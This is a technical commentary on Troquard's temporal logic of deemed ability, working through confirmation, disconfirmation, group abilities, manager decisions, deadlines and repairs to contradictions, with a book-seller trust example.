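In the simplest version of Jaster's own account, an agent is able to do something exactly when they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. For example, a darts player is able to hit the bull if they hit it in enough of the relevant situations in which they intend to. On this view, neither Susie's fluke nor the golfer's miss settles whether they have the general ability.

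The proportion covers possible situations as well as actual ones, so Jaster distinguishes it from the agent's track record, the proportion of successes among actual attempts. The track record is only evidence of the proportion across possible situations. A darts player who has thrown twice and hit the bullseye once has a track record of 50%, but might hit it in only one possible situation out of a thousand.

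Which situations are relevant depends on the context. Jaster imagines a child who can't operate most lighters but is holding one that is extremely easy to use. If we consider only situations with this lighter, the child succeeds often enough to have the specific ability to light a firecracker. If we also consider situations with other lighters, the child usually fails and so lacks the general ability. The proportion of successes required for an ability also depends on the context.

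*Ability, control, and chance* suggests with an example that ability doesn't require a high success rate. It argues that "Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds" was true, although he ran that time only under very specific conditions and had little control over his exact speed. Jaster could reply that a very low proportion of successes is enough when people are talking about records. In Troquard's logic, a modeller could keep the success rule for records and drop the failed-attempt rule, under which Bolt would have lost the ability the next time he tried to match his record and ran 9.7.

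### Requiring two results in a row

If only the two basic rules determine what counts as evidence, an agent counts as able if and only if its latest attempt succeeded. CONF_G φ is then equivalent to E_G φ, and DISC_G φ to Att_G φ ∧ ¬E_G φ. Assuming that every success is an attempt and that the record consists of separate entries, the update rule makes CAN_G φ true at a successful attempt, makes it false at a failed one, and leaves it unchanged at an entry without an attempt. CAN_G φ is false before the first attempt.

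The deemed ability thus reflects a sample of one, which is a poor estimate of a success rate. Troquard says it would be easy to represent judgments that are slower to accept both confirmation and disconfirmation. The operators already in the language are enough for this. Write E for E_G φ, and "fail" for Att_G φ ∧ ¬E_G φ. The stricter rules are:

- Two failures: DISC_G φ ↔ fail ∧ (¬E S fail). The agent fails now, it failed once before, and it has not succeeded in between.
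- Two successes: CONF_G φ ↔ E ∧ (¬fail S E). The agent succeeds now, it succeeded once before, and it has not failed in between.

Days without orders make no difference, because both ¬E and ¬fail are true on them. Each stricter rule has to replace the corresponding basic rule, since a single success would still confirm the ability if the basic success rule were kept. CONF and DISC still exclude each other, because CONF requires a success now and DISC requires a failure now.

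The table follows a seller through eight attempts. "1 to gain, 2 to lose" means that the seller gains the ability after one success and loses it after two failures in a row.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | failure | success | success | failure | success | failure | failure |
| CAN, 1 to gain, 1 to lose | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
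| CAN, 1 to gain, 2 to lose | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CAN, 2 to gain, 2 to lose | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

To compare error rates, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, independently of the others. Let the reliable seller have p = 0.9 and the unreliable one p = 0.1. Assume that only the reliable seller should count as able and the record is already long.

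If a seller counts as able after one success and as unable after one failure, its status always matches its latest result. The reliable seller then wrongly counts as unable after 10% of attempts, and the unreliable one wrongly counts as able after 10%.

**1 to gain, 2 to lose.** A seller counts as unable exactly when its last two attempts both failed, which has probability q². For the reliable seller, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For the unreliable one, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so it wrongly counts as able the other 19% of the time.

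**2 to gain, 2 to lose.** The status depends on the most recent pair of equal results in a row. To find this pair, we can read the results backwards from the latest attempt. Write S for a success and F for a failure. The seller counts as unable if the results, read backwards, begin with FF, FSFF, FSFSFF and so on, or with SFF, SFSFF, SFSFSFF and so on. The probabilities of the sequences that begin with F add up to

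q² + q²(pq) + q²(pq)² + … = q² / (1 − pq)

Those that begin with S are the same sequences with one more success in front, so their probabilities add up to p times as much. The total is

P(unable) = q²(1 + p) / (1 − pq)

For the reliable seller, this is 0.01 × 1.9 / 0.91, or about 2.1%. Swapping p and q gives the probability that a seller counts as able, which is also about 2.1% for the unreliable seller.

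| Rule | Reliable seller counts as unable | Unreliable seller counts as able |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to gain, 1 to lose | 10% | 10% |
| 1 to gain, 2 to lose | 1% | 19% |
| 2 to gain, 1 to lose | 19% | 1% |
| 2 to gain, 2 to lose | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Making only one change of status harder reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Making both changes harder reduces both kinds, because the status then changes only after two results in a row support it.

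None of these rules helps with someone who succeeds half the time, like Kenny with "seize". He would count as able half the time under the first and last rules in the table, 75% of the time under the second, and 25% under the third. People also hesitate to judge such cases. *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* describes Ava, a mediocre darts player. People often reject the claim that she is able to hit the bullseye on her next throw, but saying that she is not able to hit it also sounds wrong. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, discusses recent work that treats abilities as coming in degrees of fallibility. CAN_G φ does not come in degrees, since it is either true or false at every instant.

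Requiring two successes also has the logical drawback that doing something no longer implies being able to do it. A seller making its first delivery does not count as able to deliver. A modeller who wants to keep Elgesem's principle can use C_G φ for the simple ability to do what one is now doing and reserve CAN_G φ for an ability worth relying on.

### When the verdict affects the evidence

These error rates assume that sellers keep receiving orders whether or not they count as able. If a manager orders only from sellers that count as able, a seller that loses that status gets no more orders. It then has no chance to succeed again, so it never regains the status.

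Under the basic rules, the reliable seller receives an average of 10 more orders before its first failure excludes it. To find the average when exclusion takes two straight failures, let x be the expected number of further orders after a success, and y the expected number after a single failure. Then

x = 1 + 0.9x + 0.1y
y = 1 + 0.9x

In both cases the seller receives one more order. If that order succeeds, the expected number after it is x. If it fails, the expected number is y after the first failure and zero after the second. Solving the equations gives x = 110 for the reliable seller. The same calculation for the unreliable seller gives about 2.3 orders, compared with 1.1 under the one-failure rule. On average, the two-failure rule therefore gives a reliable seller eleven times as many orders and an unreliable seller only about one more.

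New sellers count as unable by default, so this manager would never place a first order with them unless registration counted as a confirmation or the manager placed test orders.

Waiting for a second failure also delays the response to a real change. When σ2 apologised because σ3 had closed, the basic rules would have immediately stopped counting σ2 as able. Under the two-failure rule, σ2 would still count as able, and the next client might be disappointed too.

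Failures with a common cause also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose the reliable seller's failures always come in pairs, because each warehouse problem spoils two orders in a row, with at least one success between pairs. The seller still fails 10% of the time, but every second failure now completes a pair, so the seller counts as unable after 5% of attempts rather than 1%.

### Counting successes and failures

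The formulas extend to longer runs by nesting "since". Three straight failures, for example, are

fail ∧ (¬E S (fail ∧ (¬E S fail)))

The modeller can also write a rule that follows the majority of the last five attempts, by listing the sixteen patterns with at least three failures and the sixteen with at least three successes. The reliable seller would then have a probability of about 0.9% of counting as unable, and the unreliable seller would have the same probability of counting as able. This rule therefore misclassifies each seller less often than a rule that requires two results in a row.

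No formula with only past-time operators can express "most attempts so far have succeeded" for records of every length. A monitor can evaluate any such formula with a fixed number of bits, so it has a fixed number of states. The lead of successes over failures can grow without limit, so two different leads must eventually put the monitor in the same state. If enough failures follow to cancel the smaller lead but not the larger one, the monitor will output the same result in both cases, and one result will be wrong.

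Numerical models of trust do not have this restriction. Troquard cites a 2010 model by Wang and Singh as an example of remarkable work on assessing trust from evidence, and presents his own logic as a more abstract account of confirmation and disconfirmation. Even a simple count of successes and attempts contains information that CAN does not. If their latest attempts succeeded, a seller with one success in one attempt and a seller with 95 successes in 100 both count as able under the basic rules, but the manager has far more evidence about the second.

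A complete count can also respond slowly to change. If σ2 had filled 100 orders without a failure before σ3 closed, it would have to fail 100 times in a row before its overall success rate fell to 50%. Under the rule that requires two results in a row, σ2 would no longer count as able after two failures. A manager who expects sellers to change should give recent orders more weight, or ignore old ones.

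The manager can also combine the logic with a numerical score. For example, the manager could count a success rate above 80% over a seller's last twenty orders as a confirmation, and a rate below 50% as a disconfirmation. From 50% to 80%, the persistence axioms leave the seller's status unchanged, so a seller whose rate moves between 75% and 85% does not keep gaining and losing its ability. Troquard suggests extending the temporal models to include numerical thresholds as parameters.

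He does not set the thresholds because he doubts that any single answer to how much evidence is enough would be philosophically correct for every application. Jaster's view that the sufficient proportion of successes varies with context supports him. The consequences of the two errors also vary. A client has to wait or get a refund if the repository wrongly trusts a seller, and the repository may lose a sale if it wrongly distrusts one. When a client needs two copies by Saturday and only three sellers list one, the manager may reasonably accept a seller with a single past delivery. The manager may want twenty past deliveries before ordering a valuable first edition with payment in advance.

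## Adding groups, supervisors and deadlines

The client in the bookshop wanted two copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and each seller offered only one. A manager who tracks sellers one at a time can't tell which of them could fill the order together. Troquard therefore extends the success rule, by which doing something confirms the ability to do it, to groups that act at the same time:

(E_G1 φ ∧ E_G2 ψ) → CONF_G1∪G2 (φ ∧ ψ)

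By the group-evidence rule, if G1 brings about φ while G2 brings about ψ, this confirms that together they are able to bring about both. Troquard's 2014 logic has a similar rule for C, but here the ability lasts. If a copy from σ1 and a copy from σ3 both arrive on Monday, the pair {σ1, σ3} still counts as able to supply both on Tuesday. The two sellers need not have worked together or even known about each other.

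If φ and ψ are both "the client has a copy", then φ ∧ ψ is equivalent to φ, and the rule implies only that the pair can supply one copy. To show that the pair can supply two, the manager needs two different sentences, such as "a copy from σ1 arrives" and "a copy from σ3 arrives".

Troquard applies the rule to any number of groups, but as written it combines only two. If σ1, σ3 and σ4 all deliver at once, we can use the rule to confirm a joint ability for each pair but not for all three. Its premises are about E and its conclusion is about CONF, so we can't use the conclusion as a premise to add a third seller. A modeller with clients who want three copies should add a version of the rule with three premises.

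### Why the results must be simultaneous

John turns a light on at noon, and Mary turns it off at one o'clock. Suppose the rule also accepted an ability that G1 had shown earlier:

(CAN_G1 φ ∧ E_G2 ψ) → CONF_G1∪G2 (φ ∧ ψ)

By Lasting ability, John still counts at one o'clock as able to bring it about that the light is on, while Mary is bringing it about that the light is off. The altered rule would imply that together they can have the light both on and off, so Troquard rejects it. The group-evidence rule can't produce this result, because whatever two groups are bringing about now is true now, and two true sentences can't contradict each other.

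Requiring simultaneous results also helps when agents share a resource. In Coalition Logic, a group can achieve a result if it has a joint action that guarantees it, whatever everyone else does. One of the logic's axioms lets any two groups without common members combine their abilities. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that this is too strong. In one of their examples, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory where toxic gas may leak, with only one gas mask. Either can put it on and survive, but not both. Li and Ju drop the axiom, and they count an action as available if the agent can perform it given suitable behaviour by the others. One could still defend the axiom by saying that neither man can guarantee his survival, since the other might take the mask.

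σ2 and σ3 are in the same position when σ3 has one book left. Each may have sold a copy before, on different days, but the group-evidence rule doesn't conclude from this that they can supply two. It does so only after two copies have arrived at once. From then on, however, the pair keeps its deemed ability even if σ3's stock falls back to one book.

### Larger groups and the empty group

If σ1 can supply a copy, can σ1 and σ3 together supply one? For doing, we saw Lindahl's reason to say no: a group brings something about only if every member contributes. This reason is weaker for ability, because the extra members could simply stay out of the way. In Coalition Logic larger groups do inherit abilities, and Li and Ju keep this principle in their weaker logic. Troquard finds it reasonable in some circumstances and gives two versions for deemed ability, where G′ is any group that contains G:

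- CAN_G φ → CAN_G′ φ
- CONF_G φ → CONF_G′ φ

The first version causes trouble when a seller closes. Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability* that if larger groups inherit ability from smaller ones, then when a group is unable to ensure something, so is every part of it. This makes sense in Coalition Logic, where new members never take away an action that the old members had. But in a record of evidence, a group can lose an ability because of what happens to one member. Suppose σ1 delivers on Monday, so σ1 and {σ1, σ3} both count as able. On Tuesday σ3 closes, and the manager disconfirms the pair's ability. By the first version, σ1 must now count as unable too. Since σ1 counted as able on Monday, Lasting ability then implies that something disconfirmed its ability on Tuesday, although σ1 has done nothing wrong.

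Troquard calls the second version more fundamental. It handles Tuesday correctly, because the pair loses its ability and σ1 keeps its own. But if σ1 delivers again on Wednesday, that delivery also confirms the ability of {σ1, σ3}, so the pair counts as able even though σ3 is still closed.

With twenty sellers, either version would also give each of σ1's abilities to all 524,288 groups that contain σ1, so it seems better to leave both out. A manager who needs one copy can look up σ1 directly, without a separate entry for σ1 and its neighbours.

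The empty group needs its own rule. In Coalition Logic, it is able to ensure whatever is bound to happen. Troquard suggests the axiom ¬CONF_∅ φ, under which nothing ever confirms an ability of the empty group. Deemed ability requires confirmation, so ¬CAN_∅ φ follows. The axiom also stops a modeller from attributing events that nobody causes to the empty group. If E_∅ could be true of "it is raining", then by the group-evidence rule, a delivery by σ1 on a rainy day would confirm that σ1 is able to bring about both the delivery and the rain.

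### Decisions by the manager

A manager often learns things that don't show up as deliveries or failed orders, for instance from a phone call. Troquard represents the manager as a special agent, m, who may be a person, a team or a program, and adds two rules:

- Approval: E_m CAN_G φ → CONF_G φ
- Withdrawal: E_m ¬CAN_G φ → DISC_G φ

The manager confirms G's ability by bringing it about that G counts as able, and disconfirms it by bringing it about that G does not count as able. In Troquard's example, a record shop, σ4, reports that it has received a few original copies of *The Freewheelin' Bob Dylan*, and the manager approves its ability to sell them. The shop's report has no effect before that approval. A false listing can still be approved, but only if the manager believes it.

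When a decision changes a group's status, the persistence axioms already require a confirmation or disconfirmation in a record of separate entries. The two rules therefore add something only when the status stays the same. For example, if the manager bans a seller that has never delivered anything, the seller counts as unable before and after, but the record now contains a disconfirmation, which distinguishes this seller from one that nobody has tried. (The manager can't approve an ability on the day a seller fails at it, because the two entries would contradict each other.)

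Suppose that when σ3 closes, the system lists σ1, σ2 and σ3 as each able to supply one copy, and {σ1, σ3} as able to supply two. Troquard's manager withdraws every ability of every group that contains σ3, which here means σ3's own ability and the pair's. The manager has to withdraw each one separately, because no axiom connects the abilities of different groups. If the manager withdrew only σ3's own ability, the next client who wanted two copies might be sent to {σ1, σ3}.

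This procedure would not have prevented the failed order in the original story. σ2 depends on σ3 for its books, but it keeps its entry because the group {σ2} does not contain σ3.

The procedure can also remove too much. If the manager had approved σ1, σ3 and σ4 as a group that can supply two copies, with σ3 as a reserve, the closure would end that ability too. The record would then not show that σ1 and σ4 can supply two copies without σ3. Troquard accepts this risk because a group that contains σ3 might need σ3.

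When σ3 reopens, each withdrawn ability needs a new confirmation, so the manager should keep a list of them. The manager could instead leave the abilities in place, record "σ3 is closed" as a separate fact, and order only from groups with no closed members. CAN would then represent general ability, and the recorded fact would represent a missing opportunity.

### Tasks and deadlines

The failed-attempt rule may never count against a seller that accepts orders and ignores them. Troquard deals with this by adding agreements with deadlines. TASK_G(φ, ψ) means that G has the task of bringing about φ before ψ holds, and AGREE_G(φ, ψ) means that the manager and G are now agreeing on this task. To shorten the rules, let TASK and AGREE stand for these two sentences:

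- Creation: AGREE ↔ E_G∪{m} TASK. An agreement is the manager and G together bringing it about that G has the task.
- Completion and expiry: (ψ ∨ E_G φ) → ¬TASK. The task ends when G brings about φ or the deadline arrives.
- Origin of tasks: TASK → (AGREE ∨ (TASK S AGREE)). A task exists only if the parties are agreeing on it now, or agreed on it earlier and it has existed ever since.
- Persistence of tasks: TASK → (TASK W (ψ ∨ E_G φ)). A task continues unless and until G completes it or the deadline arrives.
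- Missed deadline: (TASK S AGREE) → ((ψ ∧ ¬E_G φ) → DISC_G φ). If the task has existed since the agreement, and the deadline arrives without G bringing about φ, this disconfirms G's ability to bring about φ.

Tasks therefore behave much like deemed abilities. An agreement starts a task the way a confirmation starts an ability, and the task ends when it is completed or its deadline arrives, as an ability does when it is disconfirmed. A monitor can store each task as one bit.

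A further rule should make tasks independent of how the manager words them. In both the preprint and the journal version it says that if φ1 ↔ ψ1 and φ2 ↔ ψ2 are theorems, then so is TASK_G(φ1, ψ1) ↔ TASK_G(φ2, ψ2). This compares each objective with its own deadline. It would make "deliver before you deliver" the same task as "pay before you pay", and it would not cover two wordings of one ordinary order. Troquard's explanation makes clear that the indices are mixed up and that the rule should be:

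If φ1 ↔ φ2 and ψ1 ↔ ψ2 are theorems, then so is TASK_G(φ1, ψ1) ↔ TASK_G(φ2, ψ2).

The deadline ψ can be any sentence, not just a date. A seller might agree to deliver before σ3 reopens. If σ3 never reopens, the task stays pending forever and the seller never violates the obligation. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) similarly treats an obligation without a deadline as impossible to violate.

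### σ2 misses a deadline

Suppose σ2 tells the manager that it has changed its business model and can now supply books itself. The manager believes this and approves σ2 on day 1. On day 3 they agree that σ2 will deliver a copy before day 10, but σ2 never delivers. Let φ be "a copy from σ2 arrives" and ψ be "it is day 10", and suppose there is no other evidence about σ2.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Days 4–9 | Day 10 | Day 11 |
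|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONF | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| AGREE | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| TASK | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| TASK S AGREE | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| DISC | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CAN | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

- **Day 1.** The approval is a confirmation, by the approval rule, so σ2 counts as able, by Confirmation.
- **Day 2.** Nothing happens, and σ2 still counts as able, by Lasting ability.
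- **Day 3.** The agreement creates the task. By the creation rule, σ2 and the manager bring it about that σ2 has the task, and whatever agents bring about is true.
- **Days 4 to 9.** The task continues, by persistence of tasks, and σ2 still counts as able, by Lasting ability.
- **Day 10.** The deadline ends the task. The missed-deadline rule gives a disconfirmation, so σ2 no longer counts as able, by Disconfirmation.
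- **Day 11.** σ2 still counts as unable, by Lasting inability. It has no task, because there is no new agreement and the old task ended the day before.

The missed-deadline rule works only because "since" is strict, meaning that it excludes the present day. TASK S AGREE is therefore still true on day 10, even though the task no longer exists. If "since" included the present, the rule would require the task to exist at its deadline, which the expiry rule forbids, so no deadline would ever count as missed.

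If σ2 had delivered on day 7, the task would have ended then, so TASK S AGREE would have been false on day 10 and the deadline would have passed without effect. Delivering on day 10 would also have avoided the disconfirmation, although the task was to deliver *before* day 10. In the logic of deadlines by Jan Broersen and colleagues, meeting a condition at the same time as the deadline also counts as fulfilling it, as *Governing Governance* (2017) reports.

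Joint tasks need more care. Suppose the manager gives {σ1, σ2} the task of supplying two copies, and only σ1 delivers. At the deadline the pair loses its ability, but σ2 keeps its own, because the rule applies only to the group that had the task. If both sellers deliver at the same time on day 8, the group-evidence rule confirms the pair's ability, but no rule establishes that the pair itself brought about the joint result. Unless the manager also records this, the task stays open and the pair loses its ability on day 10, even though both books were delivered.

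In his 2014 paper, Troquard suggests an axiom that could help. If one group brings about φ and another brings about ψ, and together they have φ ∧ ψ as an objective, then together they bring about φ ∧ ψ. An agreed task could serve as the shared objective. But the axiom still requires the two deliveries to be simultaneous, so it is simpler to give each seller its own task.

### What a missed deadline shows

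σ2 might be perfectly able to deliver on day 12. Troquard acknowledges this and says only that σ2 is not deemed able "from the point of view of the system". After day 10, CAN therefore tells the manager whether σ2 can be relied on under the agreed terms. If the terms were unreasonable, for example if σ2 had agreed to deliver within an hour, missing the deadline would have the same effect.

If the copy arrives on day 12, the success rule confirms σ2's ability, so σ2 counts as able again. This may suit a client who doesn't mind waiting, but it would mislead one who needs a book by Saturday. The manager can avoid the problem by using two goals, "a copy arrives" and "a copy arrives on time", and letting a missed deadline disconfirm only the second. The late delivery then confirms that σ2 can deliver, while σ2 still counts as unable to deliver on time. Since temporal operators can't appear inside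 CAN, "on time" has to be part of a basic sentence.

A seller may also miss a deadline because it wasn't committed to meeting it. σ2 might have had the book in stock but sold it to someone who offered more. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) treats ability and commitment as separate conditions, and one agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify both. Troquard's rule treats a lack of commitment as a lack of ability. This makes little difference to a manager choosing the next seller, but it matters to one deciding whether to offer σ2 a better price or look for another supplier.

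The manager may not know whether σ2 missed the deadline. If a copy arrived on day 9 but the courier's receipt comes on day 11, a monitor that treats missing entries as "no" will record a disconfirmation on day 10. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes violated commitments from expired ones. A commitment is violated only after someone has verified that the result is missing, while one that is still unresolved at its deadline expires. The bookshop could likewise count a deadline against the seller only after someone has verified that the copy was not delivered.

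Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) note in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* that an obligation written with "until" does not specify what happens after the deadline. Under Troquard's expiry rule, σ2 no longer has the task on day 11, even if the client still wants the book. σ2 and the manager have to agree on a new deadline to keep the order open. No rule prevents them from doing so while σ2 counts as unable, because tasks do not depend on deemed abilities.

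Troquard's tasks also have no provision for cancellation. By contrast, the standard definition of a commitment in *Empty Commitments* (2026) includes a condition that releases the debtor. If the client cancels on day 5, σ2's task continues until day 10, and σ2 then loses its deemed ability for not sending a book that nobody wanted. Including cancellation in the deadline, so that ψ becomes "it is day 10 or the client has cancelled", would make things worse, because σ2 would lose its ability on day 5. What works is to add a sentence r, "the client releases G", as a third way for a task to end:

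- (ψ ∨ E_G φ ∨ r) → ¬TASK
- TASK → (TASK W (ψ ∨ E_G φ ∨ r))

These replace the rules for expiry and persistence. If the client cancels on day 5, the task no longer exists, so TASK S AGREE is false on day 10 and σ2 keeps its ability. To cover a cancellation on day 10 itself, the missed-deadline rule also needs ¬r as a condition.

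## Finding contradictions and unwanted conclusions

A record in which nothing ever happens satisfies every rule introduced so far, so the rules do not contradict each other. But the rules can contradict a record in which something happens, and they can imply things about sellers that no manager would accept. Troquard notes that no situation can both confirm and disconfirm the same ability, but he does not examine which of his rules for evidence could require a situation to do both.

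### Clashing evidence

On Friday morning, after a phone call, the manager approves σ1's ability to deliver a copy. That afternoon σ1 tries to deliver one and fails. The record has one entry per day, so both events belong to the same instant. With φ for "a copy from σ1 arrives", the entry for Friday contains lines 1 and 2, and the rest follows:

1. E_m CAN_σ1 φ
2. Att_σ1 φ ∧ ¬E_σ1 φ
3. CONF_σ1 φ, from 1 by the approval rule
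4. DISC_σ1 φ, from 2 by the failed-attempt rule
5. CAN_σ1 φ, from 3 by Confirmation
6. ¬CAN_σ1 φ, from 4 by Disconfirmation

No model fits this Friday's events. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a program that reasons from the axioms could derive that σ3 can supply a Gutenberg Bible. A monitor would give no warning of the contradiction. The update rule outputs "able" because CONF is true, while the interval operator of Havelund and Roşu outputs "not able". The rules also prove E_m CAN_G φ → (Att_G φ → E_G φ), so a seller with a fresh approval cannot fail if it tries.

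Troquard has three main rules that confirm an ability and three that disconfirm one. The table shows what happens when the conditions of a confirming rule and a disconfirming rule are both true of the same group and goal.

| | Failed attempt | Withdrawal | Missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | cannot happen | clash | cannot happen |
| Group evidence | joint success follows | clash | joint success follows |
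| Approval | clash | cannot happen | clash |

A success excludes a failed attempt and a missed deadline because the latter two require ¬E_G φ. Approval excludes withdrawal because whatever the manager brings about is true, and CAN cannot be both true and false. The clashes under "Withdrawal" occur when the manager bans a seller or a pair on the day it delivers.

Dropping the approval rule would not repair Friday, because E_m CAN_σ1 φ implies CAN_σ1 φ by itself. The manager should instead enter an approval as a plain sentence a, "the manager signs an approval of G for φ", and give disconfirmations priority in every rule that confirms:

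- (a ∧ ¬DISC_G φ) → CONF_G φ
- (E_G φ ∧ ¬DISC_G φ) → CONF_G φ
- (E_G1 φ ∧ E_G2 ψ ∧ ¬DISC_G1∪G2 (φ ∧ ψ)) → CONF_G1∪G2 (φ ∧ ψ)

The third rule also needs the exception, because it implies the old success rule when the two groups are the same and the two results are the same. σ1 now counts as unable on Friday, and a manager who wants to excuse the failure can sign again on Saturday. The drawback is that a seller banned on the day it delivers counts as unable to do what it is doing.

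### A joint success that nobody entered

The entries "joint success follows" conceal a theorem. Write 1 and 2 for two groups and 12 for the group of all their members. Troquard's published rules prove

(E_1 φ ∧ E_2 ψ ∧ Att_12 (φ ∧ ψ)) → E_12 (φ ∧ ψ)

The first two conditions imply CONF_12 (φ ∧ ψ) by the group-evidence rule, which excludes DISC_12 (φ ∧ ψ). A failed joint attempt would imply DISC_12 (φ ∧ ψ) by the failed-attempt rule, so the joint attempt succeeded.

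This consequence has some use, because it means the pair that delivered two copies at once on day 8 completes its joint task after all, provided the record also contains a joint attempt. It also resembles the axiom about shared objectives that Troquard suggested in 2014. But here it is a by-product of two rules about evidence, so a modeller who adopts both must accept it even if it doesn't suit the application.

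The theorem's conclusion is not always appropriate. Suppose, in the Led Zeppelin example, that Page, Plant and Jones are trying to have both songs written. They share that goal, but Jones contributed nothing to "Immigrant Song", and under the theorem the trio still gets credit for both songs.

*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) sets a stricter condition for group agency. Agent A assists agent B with φ if B tries and A brings it about that, if B tries, φ is true. When three people lift a piano, each assists the other two. A pair brings something about only if at least one member assists the other. Two sellers who each send a book without helping each other therefore need not count as a group that supplied two books, and the theorem is not provable in this logic.

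To block it while keeping the group-evidence rule, the modeller can count an attempt as failed only if the result is false:

(Att_G φ ∧ ¬φ) → DISC_G φ

When both books arrive, φ ∧ ψ is true and nothing disconfirms the pair's ability. The missed-deadline rule needs the same change, from ¬E_G φ to ¬φ. The priority rule alone would also block the theorem, but the pair could then lose its ability on the day both books arrived. Under the changed rules, goals have to name the seller, because if σ2 tries to bring it about that "a copy arrives" and σ1's copy arrives, this does not count as a failure by σ2.

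### Unable to deliver, able to deliver gift-wrapped

Let p be "a copy from σ1 arrives" and q be "the copy is gift-wrapped". On Monday σ1 delivers a gift-wrapped copy, and the manager records a success for both p and p ∧ q. On Tuesday a client orders a plain copy and σ1 fails to deliver it.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about p | success | failure | none |
| Evidence about p ∧ q | success | none | none |
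| CAN_σ1 p | yes | no | no |
| CAN_σ1 (p ∧ q) | yes | yes | yes |

Tuesday's attempt was at p, so it disconfirms only the ability to achieve p, and Lasting ability preserves the entry for p ∧ q. The manager will therefore refuse to send σ1 an order for a copy but will send it an order for a wrapped copy. The axioms permit this because no condition on the models connects the two goals. The set of states where p is true can be on the list of disconfirmed abilities even if the smaller set where p ∧ q is true is not.

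The repair is a rule that whatever disconfirms p disconfirms everything that entails p:

If χ → p is a theorem and p is not, then DISC_G p → DISC_G χ is a theorem.

σ1 now loses both abilities on Tuesday. If it delivers a plain copy on Thursday, it regains only the first, and the manager has to wait for a wrapped delivery or sign an approval to restore the second. The rule covers only entailments that the logic can prove. If the modeller represents "a wrapped copy from σ1 arrives" by a single basic sentence r, the rule doesn't apply until the modeller adds r → p as an axiom.

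The exception for theorems is needed because every sentence entails ⊤. Nobody brings about ⊤, so under Troquard's original failed-attempt rule, any attempt at ⊤ disconfirms the ability to bring it about. Without the exception, a single badly worded order, such as "the parcel arrives or it doesn't", would remove every ability the seller has.

The original failed-attempt rule would also cause a new contradiction. Because E is not closed under logical consequence, E_G (p ∧ q) may be true while E_G p is false. If G is also trying to bring about p, the original failed-attempt rule disconfirms p and the new rule disconfirms p ∧ q, but the original success rule confirms p ∧ q. The weaker failed-attempt rule avoids this because an attempt to bring about p counts as failed only if p is false, and then p ∧ q is false too.

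It would be a mistake to extend confirmations in the opposite direction, from p ∧ q to all its consequences, because every success would then confirm an ability to bring about ⊤. The modeller can still add selected links, such as one from wrapped copies to copies.

### Abilities that never expire

σ1 delivers on day 1 and never receives another order. By Lasting ability, it could lose its status only through a disconfirmation, and days without orders supply none. Ten years later it still counts as able, even if the owner has retired.

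An expiry rule has to count steps. On a timeline of separate days, ⊥ U φ means "φ tomorrow", as we saw, and its mirror image, ⊥ S φ, means that φ held one step ago. Write Yφ for ⊥ S φ, and "new" for "there is a success or a signed approval today". The following rule ends an ability three steps after its latest confirmation:

(YYY CONF_G φ ∧ ¬YY CONF_G φ ∧ ¬Y CONF_G φ ∧ ¬new) → DISC_G φ

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
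|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Y CONF | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| YY CONF | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| YYY CONF | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| DISC | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CAN | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The confirmation on day 1 does not expire on day 4 because there is a newer one from day 3, which expires on day 6. For a limit of n steps, the formula starts with n Ys and excludes a confirmation at each later step.

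Two shortcuts fail. Replacing ¬new with ¬CONF_G φ makes the rules circular, because under the priority rule a success confirms an ability only if nothing disconfirms it, while expiry would disconfirm the ability only if nothing confirms it. A delivery on day 6 would then fit two models, one in which σ1 keeps its ability and one in which σ1 loses it. A rule that requires only "no confirmation in the last three steps" would disconfirm every newcomer's ability on its first day.

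The formula's meaning can also depend on the software. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026), "since" may count the present instant as the one where φ was true, so ⊥ S φ means φ. The expiry rule would then require CONF to be both true and false, so it would never apply. That system has a "previously" operator, which the modeller should use instead. The monitoring tool *Reelay* (2026) has one called "pre", which refers to the previous message. If the repository logs a message for every event, three steps may pass in a minute.

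On a continuous timeline, no instant has an immediate predecessor, so ⊥ S φ is always false. *Automata and temporal logic over arbitrary linear time* also covers timelines where only some instants lack one. A calendar event avoids the problem. Let d be "a new month begins":

(d ∧ ¬new ∧ (¬CONF_G φ S (d ∧ ¬CONF_G φ ∧ (¬CONF_G φ S CONF_G φ)))) → DISC_G φ

This ends an ability when the second month begins after its latest confirmation, and it needs no "previous" instant.

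It is doubtful whether silence should count against a seller. σ1 may have had no orders because nobody wanted *Robinson Crusoe*, and an agent keeps a general practical ability even without an opportunity to use it. In Troquard's 2014 paper, a database may respond to counter-evidence by dropping the entry, flagging it, or ignoring the evidence. Flagging seems best for mere silence. The manager can leave CAN unchanged and mark an ability as stale when CAN_G φ is true but there has been no confirmation today or in the last n − 1 steps.

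### Newcomers and failures

σ4 has never had an order and σ2 failed yesterday, but both are simply "not able". As we saw, ¬DISC_G φ ∧ H¬DISC_G φ separates them, since it is true of σ4 and false of σ2. However, it is also true of a seller with a hundred deliveries and no failures. A definition of "untested" has to exclude both kinds of evidence, now and earlier:

UNTESTED_G φ = ¬CONF_G φ ∧ ¬DISC_G φ ∧ H(¬CONF_G φ ∧ ¬DISC_G φ)

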